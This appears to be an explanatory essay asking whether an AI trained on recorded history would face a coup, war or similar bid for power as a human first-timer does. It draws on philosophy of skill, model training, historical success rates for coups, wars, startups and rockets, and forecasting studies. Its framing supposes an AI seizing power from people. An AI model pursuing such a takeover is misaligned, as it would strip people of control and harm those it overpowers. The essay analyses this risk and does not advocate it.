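# Does an AI trained on all recorded history face new situations as a human first-timer does?

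## What is the disagreement, and who counts as a novice or a veteran?

Some researchers and writers worry that a future artificial intelligence (AI) with its own goals could take power from people, for instance by winning a war or staging a coup. Sceptics often reply that nobody can practise a coup on a real government, and that even very able people usually fail the first time they try something hard, so an AI that tried would probably fail too. Those who worry answer that a modern AI system has read about a great many of the coups, campaigns and business ventures on record, and that "beginner" is a strange word for it.

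Both sides are talking about experience, and they often mean different things by it. In order, the argument goes like this:

1. The most dangerous things an AI might attempt offer few or no chances to practise.
2. Deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, usually needs many examples.
3. People attempt such things for the first time and sometimes succeed, so their success rate (the share of recorded attempts that reached their aim) shows how hard these things are.
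4. A model has read the precedents, meaning the documented past cases that resemble the present one, so it may start ahead of a human first-timer.
5. Reading is not doing.

### How well the steps hold up

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued for step 1 in late 2023, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. A chess program can look many moves ahead because the rules are fixed and the whole board is in view. But with a military campaign or a new product, Lee argued, people find out what works only by trying it in the world, slowly and with a lot of help from others. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials to find a good filament for his light bulb. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Lee interviewed, replied that a cleverer designer could pick designs that tolerate error and so need less testing.

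In the comments on the Understanding AI essay, Lee and his readers argued about rockets. One side held that every simulation rests on simplifying assumptions and that only a physical test shows whether they were the right ones. A commenter replied that builders get new skyscraper designs right the first time, without testing prototypes, because they have good models of how buildings behave. Both points seem correct. Other people's trials can stand in for one's own where the results carry over, and they carry over more reliably for steel, which behaves the same way over time, than for governments and armies.

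On step 2, *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on AI and games, explains that a program which learns by trial and error must make an attempt to get each example, and that deep learning needs a great many examples. Even self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, is not very efficient in its use of examples. Lee wrote in 2023 that a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) often needs thousands of documents on a topic to start understanding it, though he expected later models to learn more from fewer. How much of a problem this is for a model depends on what counts as an example. A model has no examples of winning a war if only its own attempts count, but it has plenty if written accounts of other people's attempts count too.

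Step 3 usually comes with striking cases. Kokotajlo (2020) went through the Spanish conquest of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, where in 1521 Hernán Cortés led about 1,000 Spanish troops and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, and won. A case like that shows that such a thing can be done. It gives no success rate, which would need the failures as well. And a success rate always belongs to a task and a group of people together. The share of first-time candidates who pass a driving test says little about how hard the test is for someone who grew up driving tractors. (Whether an AI would get only one try is a separate dispute.)

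Katja Grace, who writes about risks from AI, supports both of the last two steps. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because he draws on what millions of other people worked out before him. An AI system plausibly gets much of that knowledge by reading the internet, and Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at drawing on it. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, goes further and supposes a system that starts with knowledge of all public data and remembers perfectly whatever it learns later.

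But Grace also notes that people inherit knowledge without reading, by copying habits and customs, learning directly from other people, and receiving objects that have knowledge built into them. A factory owner benefits from the thinking of the people who built the factory, even though that thinking may not be written down anywhere. She expects that AI systems could use these sources too, if people gave them the same opportunities. So a person can accept both step 4 and step 5, and the remaining disagreement is about how much can be learned from reading.

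### Four generals

Suppose that four generals each have to fight a battle tomorrow. The example is invented.

Three of them are *first-timers*, meaning they are attempting a kind of act they have never attempted, whatever they may have read or practised. One of the three came up through the supply office, never studied battles and never commanded an exercise. She is probably the kind of person most people picture when they hear "novice".

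Another first-timer has studied military history for thirty years. He can explain why one army broke at a river crossing and another did not, but he has never commanded troops in the field. He is a *reader*, who knows the precedents well from written accounts but has practised none of the skills involved. The third general is a *rehearsed first-timer*, who has commanded in war games and field exercises for years and corrected many mistakes there, but never against a real enemy. The fourth is a *veteran*. She has commanded a battle, or something close to one, and has had feedback on the result.

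Feedback matters in that last definition because a general who won by luck and never found out why has little to correct himself with. The phrase "something close to one" also matters, because it leaves open whether a year of commanding peacekeepers counts, or whether a small battle is practice for a large one. People who disagree about whether an AI is a novice may be disagreeing about how close is close enough. The labels therefore fit an actor only with respect to a kind of act, so the same woman can be a veteran of land war and only a reader of naval war. Real officers also read and rehearse, so they rarely fit one category as neatly as these four do.

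### Knowing that and knowing how

The reader has *descriptive knowledge*, meaning facts he could put into sentences. The veteran has *practised skill*, the ability to do something reliably because she has done it and corrected her errors. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether these are two kinds of knowledge or one.

The modern argument starts with the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held in the 1940s that knowing how to do something is distinct from knowing that something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reviews his arguments, the most famous of which is a regress. Suppose that a person can act intelligently only by first considering a relevant truth intelligently. Considering is itself an act, so it would require an earlier act of considering, and so on without end, and nobody could ever start. Ryle also argued, more simply, that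 no list of truths would make a stupid player clever as soon as he heard it.

In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how is just a kind of knowing that. Roughly, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. The obvious objection is that someone can know this without knowing how to swim. Suppose an instructor points to a swimmer and tells a pupil, "that is a way in which you could swim too". The pupil believes it, and it is true, but she might still drown if she fell in.

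Defenders of the view reply that the pupil knows the right fact in the wrong way. She knows it as a spectator, and needs to grasp it under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics find this phrase obscure, or suspect that it brings back Ryle's know-how under another name, and Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argued that the idea cannot adequately solve the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparison with a computer program. On her account, representing a task practically means having it broken down into steps one can already carry out. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, calls the 2001 proposal "highly contested".

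We can answer the question about AI without settling this debate, as Stanley and Williamson's later paper *Skill* (2017) shows. They consider an objection about two surgeons who know the same published journals. When a surprising complication arises, the expert adjusts her scalpel and the novice fails to. Stanley and Williamson accept the example. They say skill is a disposition to form the knowledge that an action needs, at the moment of acting. The expert comes to know what to do with this patient now, and a general formula would not have given her that knowledge.

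Even if all know-how is knowledge of facts, some of the relevant facts are not in the journals, because nobody can know them until the patient is on the table. Followers of Ryle would say the novice lacks an ability, and Stanley and Williamson would say she lacks a disposition to know. Either way, there is a gap between the novice and the veteran surgeon, and researchers can measure its size and how much of it reading closes.

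Psychologists have an account of how people close this gap. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) builds on the models of Paul Fitts and John Anderson, in which a learner starts with explicit instructions, follows them slowly and with effort, and through practice turns them into automatic routines. If that is right, the reader has started the process that the veteran finished, but he lacks practice, and how much he lacks will differ from one task to another. A general's work is partly deliberation, where slow, explicit knowledge may be enough, and partly quick judgement under pressure, where it may not.

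### Three ways for a situation to be new

The surgeon's complication was a surprise, but a situation can be new in several ways, and reading helps differently with each.

A situation may be *new to the actor*. For example, a general may never have crossed a river under fire, though hundreds of others have and some of them wrote about it. Reading can help most in this case, because the general can learn from their experience.

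A situation may be *absent from the record*, as when a battle involves a weapon that no army has used before. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) press this point against AI in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. A learning program adjusts itself until its average error on past examples is small. That error is a fair estimate of its future error only if future cases come from the same source, with the same mix of possibilities, as the past ones. If the world has changed since then, even excellent results on past examples don't guarantee good results on new ones.

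They borrow the example of a gamble to show how an average can mislead. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But over time, a player who keeps playing gets about as many bad rounds as good ones, and each pair multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. As a result, almost every player ends up poor even though the average keeps growing.

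Landgrebe and Smith are about as sceptical as anyone in this debate, since they hold that general AI is mathematically impossible. Their statistical point is sound and does not depend on that conclusion, but it is weaker than it may look. The lack of a guarantee does not mean that an AI will fail, and a human who has learnt about war from books has no guarantee either. We would need to know which of the two copes better in situations the record doesn't cover.

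Finally, *an opponent who adapts* may make the situation new. Lee quotes the soldiers' saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy. Part of the reason is that the enemy is also planning, and may have read the same books. The better known a precedent is, the easier it is for the other side to expect it. Stanley and Williamson give the example of a basketball player who throws a feint and has to know that this defender is likely to fall for it now. A defender who fell for it five minutes ago may be waiting for it. Reading still helps somewhat, because countermoves have precedents too, but it helps less when both sides have done it.

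### How a language model learns

A model's place among the four generals depends on how its developers make it. A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. *The New Associationism* (2026), a paper on human and machine learning, says that a neural network's weights hold virtually no information about the tasks ahead at the start.

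The first stage is *pretraining*. A computer feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next piece with the piece that really follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right piece more likely. It repeats this over far more text than any person could read. A model that predicts accounts of battles well must have learned something about how battles go. The kind of knowledge this involves is debatable. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, grant language models "instrumental" knowledge, which consists of certain abilities, and ask how far it includes the "worldly" knowledge that people have.

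*Reinforcement learning* comes next. The model makes an attempt, a person or an automatic check scores it, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Developers use this stage to teach specific skills, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) names mathematics and coding. They also use it to make models give answers people like. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) described predicting text and producing answers people like as the two main drivers of learning in general-purpose systems at the time.

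After training, a model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. It works with what training left in the weights plus its *context*, the limited amount of text it can take in at one time. If a first try fails and the record of the failure is in the context, the model can use it on the second try. Once that text is gone, the lesson is lost unless somebody saves it in notes or trains a new version on it. Current models largely lack *continual learning*, the lasting improvement from experience after training that people get on the job.

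One model can therefore be like several of the generals at once. For coups and wars, pretraining makes it something like the reader. In programming, it has made many scored attempts, and "veteran" may not be too strong a word, because code that passes its tests in training is much like code that passes its tests at work. Most of what people fear from AI falls between these two cases, in tasks such as persuading strangers or running an organisation, where training exercises only partly resemble the real thing.

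## Whose attempts do the human success rates count?

Researchers have calculated human success rates that could help in judging how hard it would be for an AI to seize power or win a war. About half of recorded coup attempts succeed. States that start wars win more often than they lose. Roughly one in five first-time founders with venture capital takes a company public, and developers who have never reached orbit usually lose their first rocket. Each figure depends on what the researchers counted as an attempt and as a success, and on how much the people involved had already practised.

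### Coups

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They define an attempt as an illegal and open effort by the military or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting chief executive. It succeeds if the plotters take power and hold it for at least seven days, so the Soviet officials who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 count as failures. Powell and Thyne admit that the one-week line is somewhat arbitrary. The main alternative is to ask whether the plotters got the government they wanted, but nobody can reliably tell what that was, since coup leaders almost always claim to be promoting democracy and freedom.

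The rate has barely changed as researchers have added cases. *coups and regimes*, a later analysis of the updated data, gives 245 successes in 491 attempts since 1950. On the project's website, Powell has since added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions, so the totals will change. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a separate registry that runs from 1945 to early 2026, has 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts, a 54% success rate. Counting its 281 conspiracies as failures lowers the rate to 41%. Powell and Thyne leave out such plots because the press often misses them and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression.

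Powell and Thyne's definition also limits the count to plotters from the armed forces, the security services or the government. They started from 14 older datasets and removed hundreds of events, including 153 cases of rebel or insurgent fighting, 43 popular protests and 18 efforts by foreign governments or mercenaries. Their definition excludes, for example, the Tanzanian army's removal of the Ugandan ruler Idi Amin in 1979. The 50% success rate is therefore for people who already held a position inside the state they were trying to take over.

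Most people who attempted a coup were probably first-timers, because few people ever attempt one. But they had spent years, often decades, in the institution they used to attempt it. A colonel attempting a first coup has already given thousands of orders and seen the results.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) sorts coup attempts by their leaders' rank. Attempts from the top of the armed forces succeeded about two times in three, attempts by middle-ranking officers about two times in five, and attempts from the lowest ranks less than a third of the time. It seems unlikely that generals do better because they have read more about coups than sergeants have. Years of practice and authority over other people both rise with rank, so these figures can't separate their effects.

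A few plotters have tried more than once. Jerry Rawlings led a failed uprising in Ghana in May 1979, took power a few weeks later when fellow soldiers freed him from custody, and took power again at the end of 1981. TRT World's *1950 to 2023* (2023) describes how officers under Assimi Goïta removed Mali's president in August 2020, then fell out with the interim president, which led to another coup in May 2021. These cases don't give a success rate for repeat plotters. Powell and Thyne record each attempt's country, date and outcome but not the leader's earlier attempts, so their data can't show whether repeat plotters do better than first-timers.

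Few plotters should be veterans of earlier attempts in any case. Someone who succeeds usually ends up in charge and has no reason to try again, and someone who fails risks prison, exile or death, as *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out. Plotters could also learn from coups abroad. In *Are Coups Really Contagious?* (2018), Michael Miller, Michael Joseph and Dorothy Ohl tested whether a coup in one country makes coups elsewhere more likely, and found little sign of it. Their test was about when people attempt coups, so it doesn't show whether plotters who had studied foreign coups did better at their own.

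The severe penalties also affect the success rate. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that nobody would stage a coup without some assurance that it will work. The 491 attempts are spread over more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), so nobody tried in about 96% of country-years. The attempts presumably came at moments that looked promising to people well placed to judge. Plotters who had to strike on a random date would surely succeed less than 50% of the time.

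Even so, the success rate varies a great deal between countries. In the updated data, plotters in Haiti succeeded in 9 of 13 attempts and plotters in Venezuela in none of 13. Haitian officers are unlikely to have been so much more skilled, so the country and the moment seem to matter at least as much as anything the plotters knew.

### Wars and companies

For wars, researchers usually ask how often the side that started the war won it. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam's *Democracies at War* (2002) covers wars between states from 1816 to 1987, excluding draws. Dictatorships won about 60% of the wars they started and democracies about 93%, though the data contain only around fifteen wars started by democracies. Reiter and Stam argue that this is partly because elected leaders expect voters to punish a defeat, so they mostly start wars they are likely to win. As with coups, the success rate partly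 reflects how carefully people choose which wars to start.

The human success rates also measure the work of very large organisations. A president who has never led a country at war still commands officers who have trained for it their whole careers, some of whom have usually fought before. Calling such a war a "first attempt" is accurate for the president but misleading for nearly everyone else involved.

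In a 2014 study, Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam examined how military service affects what leaders later do in office. The leaders most likely to start wars and other armed disputes were those who had served in the military without seeing combat. Many of them would be rehearsed first-timers, trained but never tested against a real enemy. But the study doesn't show that these leaders were more likely to lose the wars they started.

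*Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (2010), by Paul Gompers and colleagues, compared first-time and repeat founders of companies backed by venture capital, counting a company as a success if it went public. Founders who had succeeded before succeeded again about 30% of the time. First-time founders succeeded about 20% of the time, as did founders whose earlier company had failed, so the experience of failing seems to have helped very little. Gompers and colleagues think the successful founders' advantage comes partly from skill, especially at picking the right industry at the right time, and partly from reputation, because suppliers, customers and investors prefer to deal with someone who has a good record. The 20% rate for first-time founders leaves out everyone whom venture capitalists turned away.

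### Rockets

Rocket launches give the cleanest comparison between beginners and veterans, because it's usually clear whether a launch worked and a regulator has sorted the launches by the developer's prior experience.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States. To estimate the danger to people on the ground, it needs to know how likely a rocket is to fail. In October 2000 it proposed assuming a 31% chance of failure on each of the first 15 flights of every new rocket. It then examined the historical record with the US Air Force and concluded that the failure rate on a new rocket's first launches depends heavily on who built it.

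The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) reports launch results for expendable rockets (those that fly only once) worldwide from 1980 to 2002. Operators who had never had a successful launch succeeded in 3 of 11 attempts (27%), while experienced developers succeeded in 13 of 18 (72%). The FAA presents these counts as evidence about first and second launches but doesn't say how many there were of each.

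With so few launches, luck could produce a gap, but probably not one this large. If experience made no difference and the 13 failures fell at random among the 29 launches, a split at least this improbable would occur about 3 times in 100 (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p ≈ 0.027).

Pooling the beginners with the veterans gives 16 successes in 29 launches, or 55%, which matches neither group's rate. Most of the figures people quote, including the claim that about half of new rockets fail the first time, are pooled in this way. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* puts the loss rate on the maiden flights of brand-new rockets at 50% since 1990, or 3 in 10 since 2000. A count in The Space Review of the first orbital attempt by each of 48 rocket families lists 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures.

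The FAA's *Flight Safety Analysis Handbook* (2011) extends the record to 2008, covers only first launches, and lists each rocket by name. New developers failed in 13 of 16 first launches, and experienced developers in 7 of 24 (p ≈ 0.003). A summary table in the same handbook lists 11 failures in 14 launches for new developers, nearly the same rate. Another four of the experienced developers' first launches continued with degraded performance. Even if those count as failures, experienced developers succeeded 54% of the time and new developers 19%, but the evidence for a gap is weaker (p ≈ 0.05).

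A newer count, from Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018), covers only experienced developers and found 15 failures in 151 first and second flights of their rockets between 1980 and 2017. It isn't directly comparable with the FAA's count, because it treats an existing rocket with a new engine or a different upper stage as a new rocket, while the FAA required a much bigger change. For comparison, *Satellite statistics*, on Jonathan's Space Pages, has figures for all orbital launches, most of them by rockets that had flown many times before.

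| Who launched, and what | Period | Attempts | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers, new rocket (FAA guide) | 1980–2002 | 11 | 8 | 27% |
| Experienced developers, new rocket (FAA guide) | 1980–2002 | 18 | 5 | 72% |
| Newcomers, first launch (FAA handbook) | 1980–2008 | 16 | 13 | 19% |
| Experienced developers, first launch (FAA handbook) | 1980–2008 | 24 | 7 | 71% |
| Experienced developers, first two flights, modified models included (Cross and Vesely) | 1980–2017 | 151 | 15 | 90% |
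| Everyone, all orbital launches (Jonathan's Space Pages) | 2025 | 329 | 8 | 98% |

### What the newcomers lacked

The FAA's 2005 guide counts a developer as experienced if it has produced at least one rocket with an estimated chance of failure of 33% or less. By the FAA's method of estimating, two launches without a failure are enough. So either the large gap between the groups opens up after fairly little practice, or it reflects something other than practice.

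The gap between newcomers and experienced developers could reflect talent, because developers count as experienced only after succeeding. Those that are bad at building rockets stay in the newcomer group or give up. Four of the newcomers in the handbook lost their rocket on its first flight and never flew that rocket again. Gompers and colleagues could separate founders who had failed before from those who had succeeded, but the FAA's split doesn't make that distinction for rocket developers.

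There is also some evidence that developers learn. The FAA found that newcomers' rockets fail distinctly more often on their first two launches than on later ones. Some of that may be because developers whose rockets fail early drop out, but individual developers do improve. SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit in September 2008. For a hypothetical new rocket from an experienced developer, Cross and Vesely estimate a 13% chance of failure on the first flight, 7% after one successful flight and about 1% after ten. They attribute early failures to problems such as design errors, poor quality control and installation mistakes, which developers find and fix as they fly.

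The 2011 handbook gives the example of a fictitious new rocket, the Glob-6. In an analysis sponsored by the manufacturer, an independent organisation uses the failure rates of the rocket's subsystems to estimate a chance of failure below 5%. If the manufacturer is a newcomer, the historical record suggests a chance near 75%. The FAA reports that analyses built up from subsystems have often been too optimistic in this way, because they handle human error and the interactions between systems badly. Each part may work well on its own, but a new developer has never made them work together in flight.

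The FAA called the developer's experience the dominant factor in whether a new rocket works, and noted that inexperience often shows up as design flaws and human error. It also considered the number of stages, the type of propulsion and the developer's country, but none stood out in the same way. But newcomers probably have less money and fewer experienced staff, and they may find it harder to get time on test stands and launch sites. The FAA did not adjust its count for these differences.

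Some newcomers fail more because of how they choose to work. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft circular opened for comment in August 2025, says that developers who follow a "fail fast, fail forward" approach, accepting some failures in order to learn quickly, lose more rockets in early flights than those who try to fix every weakness before launch. It also says that developers with immature safety programmes are generally more likely to fail.

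Money alone doesn't seem to explain whether a first launch succeeds. *Small Launchers 2025* (Kulu, 2025) reports that Relativity Space raised over $1.3 billion but cancelled its first rocket after a partial failure in 2023, and that ABL raised over $500 million but lost its first rocket the same year. Blue Origin had never reached orbit before January 2025, yet the first launch of its New Glenn rocket that month was nearly flawless, according to Payload's *Q1 2025 global orbital launch attempts by country* (2025). It had a very rich owner and years of flights with a smaller rocket, however. Europe's Ariane 6 partly failed on its first launch, although its makers had decades of experience. I would not rely on any of these cases, since each is one launch picked from many.

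### What both groups could read

Newcomers and experienced developers could read much the same textbooks, technical reports and published accident investigations. This is an inference, because the FAA did not ask what anyone had read. If it is right, most of the gap between 19% and 71% would have to come from practice, talent, or advantages like money and staff, rather than from differences in reading.

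An established developer has its own files on earlier rockets, including embarrassing details it never published, which newcomers don't have. Export controls also keep some rocket technology from foreign newcomers. So some of the apparent benefit of practice may come from private documents.

A beginner can learn the odds of success by reading without improving them much. Before Virgin Orbit's first launch in May 2020, which failed, company vice president Will Pomerantz told reporters that "history has not been kind to maiden flights", according to SpaceNews.

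Still, the literature must help newcomers. Another article in The Space Review argues against judging modern rockets by the first launches of the space age, when essentially nobody knew how to build a successful space booster. Today's newcomers start from what those early engineers learned. A newcomer without access to that record would presumably succeed less than 19% of the time, though the FAA's data can't confirm this because everyone in them had access to it.

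### First attempts by practised people

Very few people in any of these counts resemble the general who has read about battles for thirty years and never commanded troops. A new rocket company hires people who have designed engines or written guidance software elsewhere, and it can run its engines on the ground for years before its first launch. The newcomers' 19% to 27% is therefore a success rate for people who have practised the component skills, and often rehearsed a lot, but are combining them for the first time. The experienced developers were also flying a new rocket for the first time, so their 71% or 72% is the rate for people who had already done something similar. The 98% for all launches in 2025 comes mostly from veterans repeating what they have already done.

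In its draft circular, the FAA has to decide how similar past experience must be to count, the same question that came up with the general who had commanded peacekeepers. The FAA proposes counting a developer's experience only if it came from vehicles of similar scale and technology. Amateur rocketry doesn't count as experience with orbital launches, and launch experience doesn't count as experience with reentry.

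Coup plotters fall between the two groups of rocket developers. Most have never attempted a coup, but they have long practice in the institution they use, and they choose their moment. Their 50% is a rate for first attempts by well-placed insiders. The figures for wars cover both leaders who have never fought one and professional officers who may have fought several. First-time founders are the hardest to classify, because the 20% includes both people with twenty years in their industry and people who have just left university.

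None of these figures is a success rate for people who had only read about the task, because such people are rarely allowed to try. Armies don't give a division to a historian, and investors don't put $500 million into a rocket company without engineers. So we can't learn from the human record how often people who had only read would succeed, or how much reading helped the people who did try. Measuring the effect of reading would require comparing people who had practised equally but read different amounts, and none of these figures comes from such a comparison.

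## Does reading about precedents help a person who has never done the thing?

Greek and Roman writers argued about this question long before psychologists tested it. It was a practical worry because their states often put elected politicians in charge of armies, including some with little or no experience of command.

Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC who had commanded cavalry, named three ways to become a general. In W. R. Paton's translation, quoted in Laudator Temporis Acti's *How to Become a General* (2021), a man can study histories, take systematic instruction from experienced men, or acquire the habit through practice. Polybius complained that the generals then leading the Achaean League, the federation of Greek cities he came from, had done none of these. In another translation, quoted in Parallel Narratives' *Polybius Describes How to Assess the Characteristics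 of Good Leaders*, the second way is to study treatises by specialists. The Greek means roughly a methodical handing-down from experienced men, which could be a lesson or a book.

Polybius thought practice was the best of the three. Moore (2017), in *Learning from Experience*, notes that this may seem strange from a historian who promoted history as training for public life, and finds the explanation in another passage. There, Polybius recommends history because it lets people learn from others' misfortunes without the suffering, though he admits that one's own misfortunes teach more vividly and so more effectively.

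Polybius's account of the Roman navy shows how much can be lost by learning from experience. In the First Punic War, against Carthage, the Romans went to sea as beginners (modern historians think Polybius exaggerated their inexperience). They lost several fleets to storms and to the Carthaginians, and twice gave up on naval war. In 241 BC they won the deciding battle with lighter loads and better-trained crews, having corrected the faults that lost them an earlier battle at Drepana. A rich state can survive such losses while it learns, but a general who loses his first battle may not get to fight another.

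Polybius also thought that lessons fade when people only hear about them. The Gauls who had lived through a terrible defeat by Rome kept the peace for the rest of their lives. Then a younger generation with no experience of defeat broke it, though they had presumably heard the story from their fathers.

### Marius and Lucullus

In 107 BC the Romans elected Gaius Marius consul, one of their two heads of state for the year, and he took over the war against Jugurtha, king of Numidia in North Africa. Marius had spent his life in the army and came from a family that had never held high office. Sallust, in *The War with Jugurtha*, gives him a speech mocking the nobles who had held such commands before him. He says that some of them began to read Roman history and Greek military manuals only after they had won the election, and that he had learned by serving in the field what they learned from books.

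Much of Marius's complaint in his speech is about timing, although the speech is usually taken as an attack on book learning and he does boast that he never studied Greek literature. He says a man should prepare for the job before he gets it, and that a consul who has never been on campaign ends up looking for somebody else to command him. This complaint applies less to someone who has studied war for thirty years. The speech is also a politician's attack on his rivals, and Sallust wrote it himself, as ancient historians often did, more than sixty years later.

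A note in an edition of Sallust's *Jugurthine War* discusses whether the joke was really about Lucius Lucullus. Marius could not have meant Lucullus, who took command of a war in Asia a generation later, but Sallust might have attributed a joke from his own time to Marius.

In *Academica* (translated in 1933), Cicero praises Lucullus, who he says left Rome a beginner in military matters, spent the journey questioning experts and reading military history, and "arrived in Asia a made general". Cicero says that such a mind did not need the training that experience gives. He emphasizes Lucullus's memory for facts, which he considers more useful in practical affairs than a memory for words.

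Cicero, a friend and admirer of Lucullus, left out that Lucullus had already commanded a fleet about ten years before that voyage. He had won battles at sea in an earlier war against the same enemy, King Mithridates of Pontus, but had not yet led a large campaign on land. In the land campaign that followed, he won great victories, but his soldiers eventually refused to follow him, and the Romans gave the command to Pompey. Nobody can say whether more experience beforehand would have taught him how to keep their loyalty.

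### Cajamarca

The best-known modern argument that reading helps win wars is about the Spanish conquest of Peru. On 16 November 1532, in the town of Cajamarca, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had an army of perhaps 80,000 nearby.

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond attributes the capture of Atahualpa mainly to horses, steel weapons, disease and the political organisation that brought the Spaniards there, but he thinks writing also contributed. The Spaniards came from a literate society with records of thousands of years of human behaviour, including wars against distant peoples. Atahualpa had heard of nothing like them, and did not know that Spaniards had conquered Panama or that Hernán Cortés had seized the Aztec ruler Moctezuma thirteen years earlier. He came to the meeting with mostly unarmed attendants, and once captured, he seems to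 have believed that the Spaniards would take a ransom and leave.

Pizarro could not read, but Diamond argues that he still belonged to a literate tradition and modelled his plan on what Cortés had done. Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that the conquistadors instead followed routines that Spaniards had worked out over decades in the Caribbean and on the mainland, including taking the local ruler prisoner. Pizarro had been in the Americas since 1502, had served on several expeditions there and had already explored the coast of Peru. With thirty years of experience, he did not need a book or Cortés's example to give him the idea of capturing the ruler.

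Pizarro was a veteran by the definitions used to classify the four generals. So was Atahualpa, who had just won a civil war against his half-brother Huáscar, but he had fought a different kind of enemy. According to Diamond, an envoy who had visited the Spaniards on their march told Atahualpa that they were not real fighting men.

The case seems to support Diamond better on Atahualpa's side than on Pizarro's. A one-sentence warning that these strangers had taken another ruler hostage could have been very valuable to Atahualpa, because staying away from a meeting takes no practice. Pizarro's side of the encounter did take practice, which his men had. If this is right, precedents are most useful to a first-timer when the lesson is a fact he can act on with skills he already has.

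It is much harder to tell whether *writing* mattered. Word of mouth would have served Atahualpa just as well, and the Incas had fast messengers and kept records on knotted cords, but they had no contact with anyone who knew about Mexico. The Spaniards also had advantages in weapons, horses and timing, so we can't know whether a better-informed Atahualpa would have fared better.

### Predicting what the other side will do

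A general who has studied many conflicts ought at least to be better than a beginner at guessing an opponent's next move. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested something close to this in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004). They described eight real conflicts, including a nurses' strike, a hostile takeover bid and a dispute between nations preparing for war. They chose obscure conflicts or disguised them, so that few people would recognise them. For each one, they listed three to six possible decisions and asked people to pick the one the parties had really made.

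Experts in conflict, forecasting or the relevant field made 106 forecasts by email, in their own time. University students made 169 forecasts in lecture theatres, for pay. The experts were right 32% of the time and the students 29%, while random guessing would have been right 28% of the time.

Before giving talks on forecasting, Green and Armstrong asked 77 audience members how accurate they expected experts and students to be. The average guess was 45% for experts and 30% for students, and the guess for students was about right.

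The results varied far more between conflicts than between groups. Experts and students both did well on the nurses' dispute (73% and 68%), and both did badly on the takeover, where experts got none of their eight forecasts right and students got one of ten. With so few forecasts, a modest advantage for experts could have gone unnoticed. By a rough calculation that treats the forecasts as independent, the margin of error on the three-point gap between the groups is about 11 points either way.

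Longer experience didn't help either. Experts with less than five years in conflict management were right 36% of the time, and those with more were right 29%. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), a press release from the society that published the study, adds that forecasts made with high confidence were right 28% of the time and those made with low confidence 41%. Neither gap is large enough to rule out luck, so the results don't show that experience or confidence makes people worse at forecasting, but there is no sign that either makes them better.

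Green and Armstrong give several reasons why people might spend years on conflicts without learning to predict them. Serious conflicts are rare in any one career, and each looks different from the last. They can last so long that the expert has moved on before the outcome is known. Adversaries leak false information. A leader who hears a prediction may act to prevent the predicted outcome, so nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. In the terms used for the four generals, many of these experts had done the thing but lacked the feedback that would make them veterans.

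The study is a limited test of whether reading helps. It hid who the parties were, so the experts could not use what they knew about those particular people, whereas a real general usually knows who the enemy is. It also compared the experts with university students, who already know something about strikes and takeovers.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a twenty-year study in which 284 experts made 82,361 forecasts about politics and economics. Specialists did no better in their own field than well-informed people forecasting outside theirs, but both groups did better than undergraduates who had read only a short briefing. In a magazine article, Armstrong cites the study less specifically, as having found that experts were no more accurate than novices. Tetlock's results suggest that general reading helps a beginner up to a point, and that reading further in one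 subject adds little to the accuracy of unaided forecasts.

### Using precedents deliberately

Green and Armstrong had asked people only for their judgement and left it to them whether to think of past cases. In a later study, *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007), they had experts do this step by step. Each expert listed similar past conflicts, noted how each resembled and differed from the present one, rated how close it was, and wrote down which decision it pointed to. An administrator, rather than the expert, then turned the closest case into a forecast.

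Accuracy on the eight conflicts rose from 32% to 46%. It reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one. The 60% applies only to this subgroup, though Armstrong gives it as the accuracy of the method as a whole. We also can't tell from it how much the direct experience contributed, since these experts probably differed from the others in many ways.

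An experiment from Green and Armstrong's first paper suggests that knowing actual cases helps, and that imagining similar situations does little for people who don't know any. They asked some students to imagine 100 situations like the one described and estimate how many would lead to each decision. Other students picked the most likely decision. Both groups were right 33% of the time.

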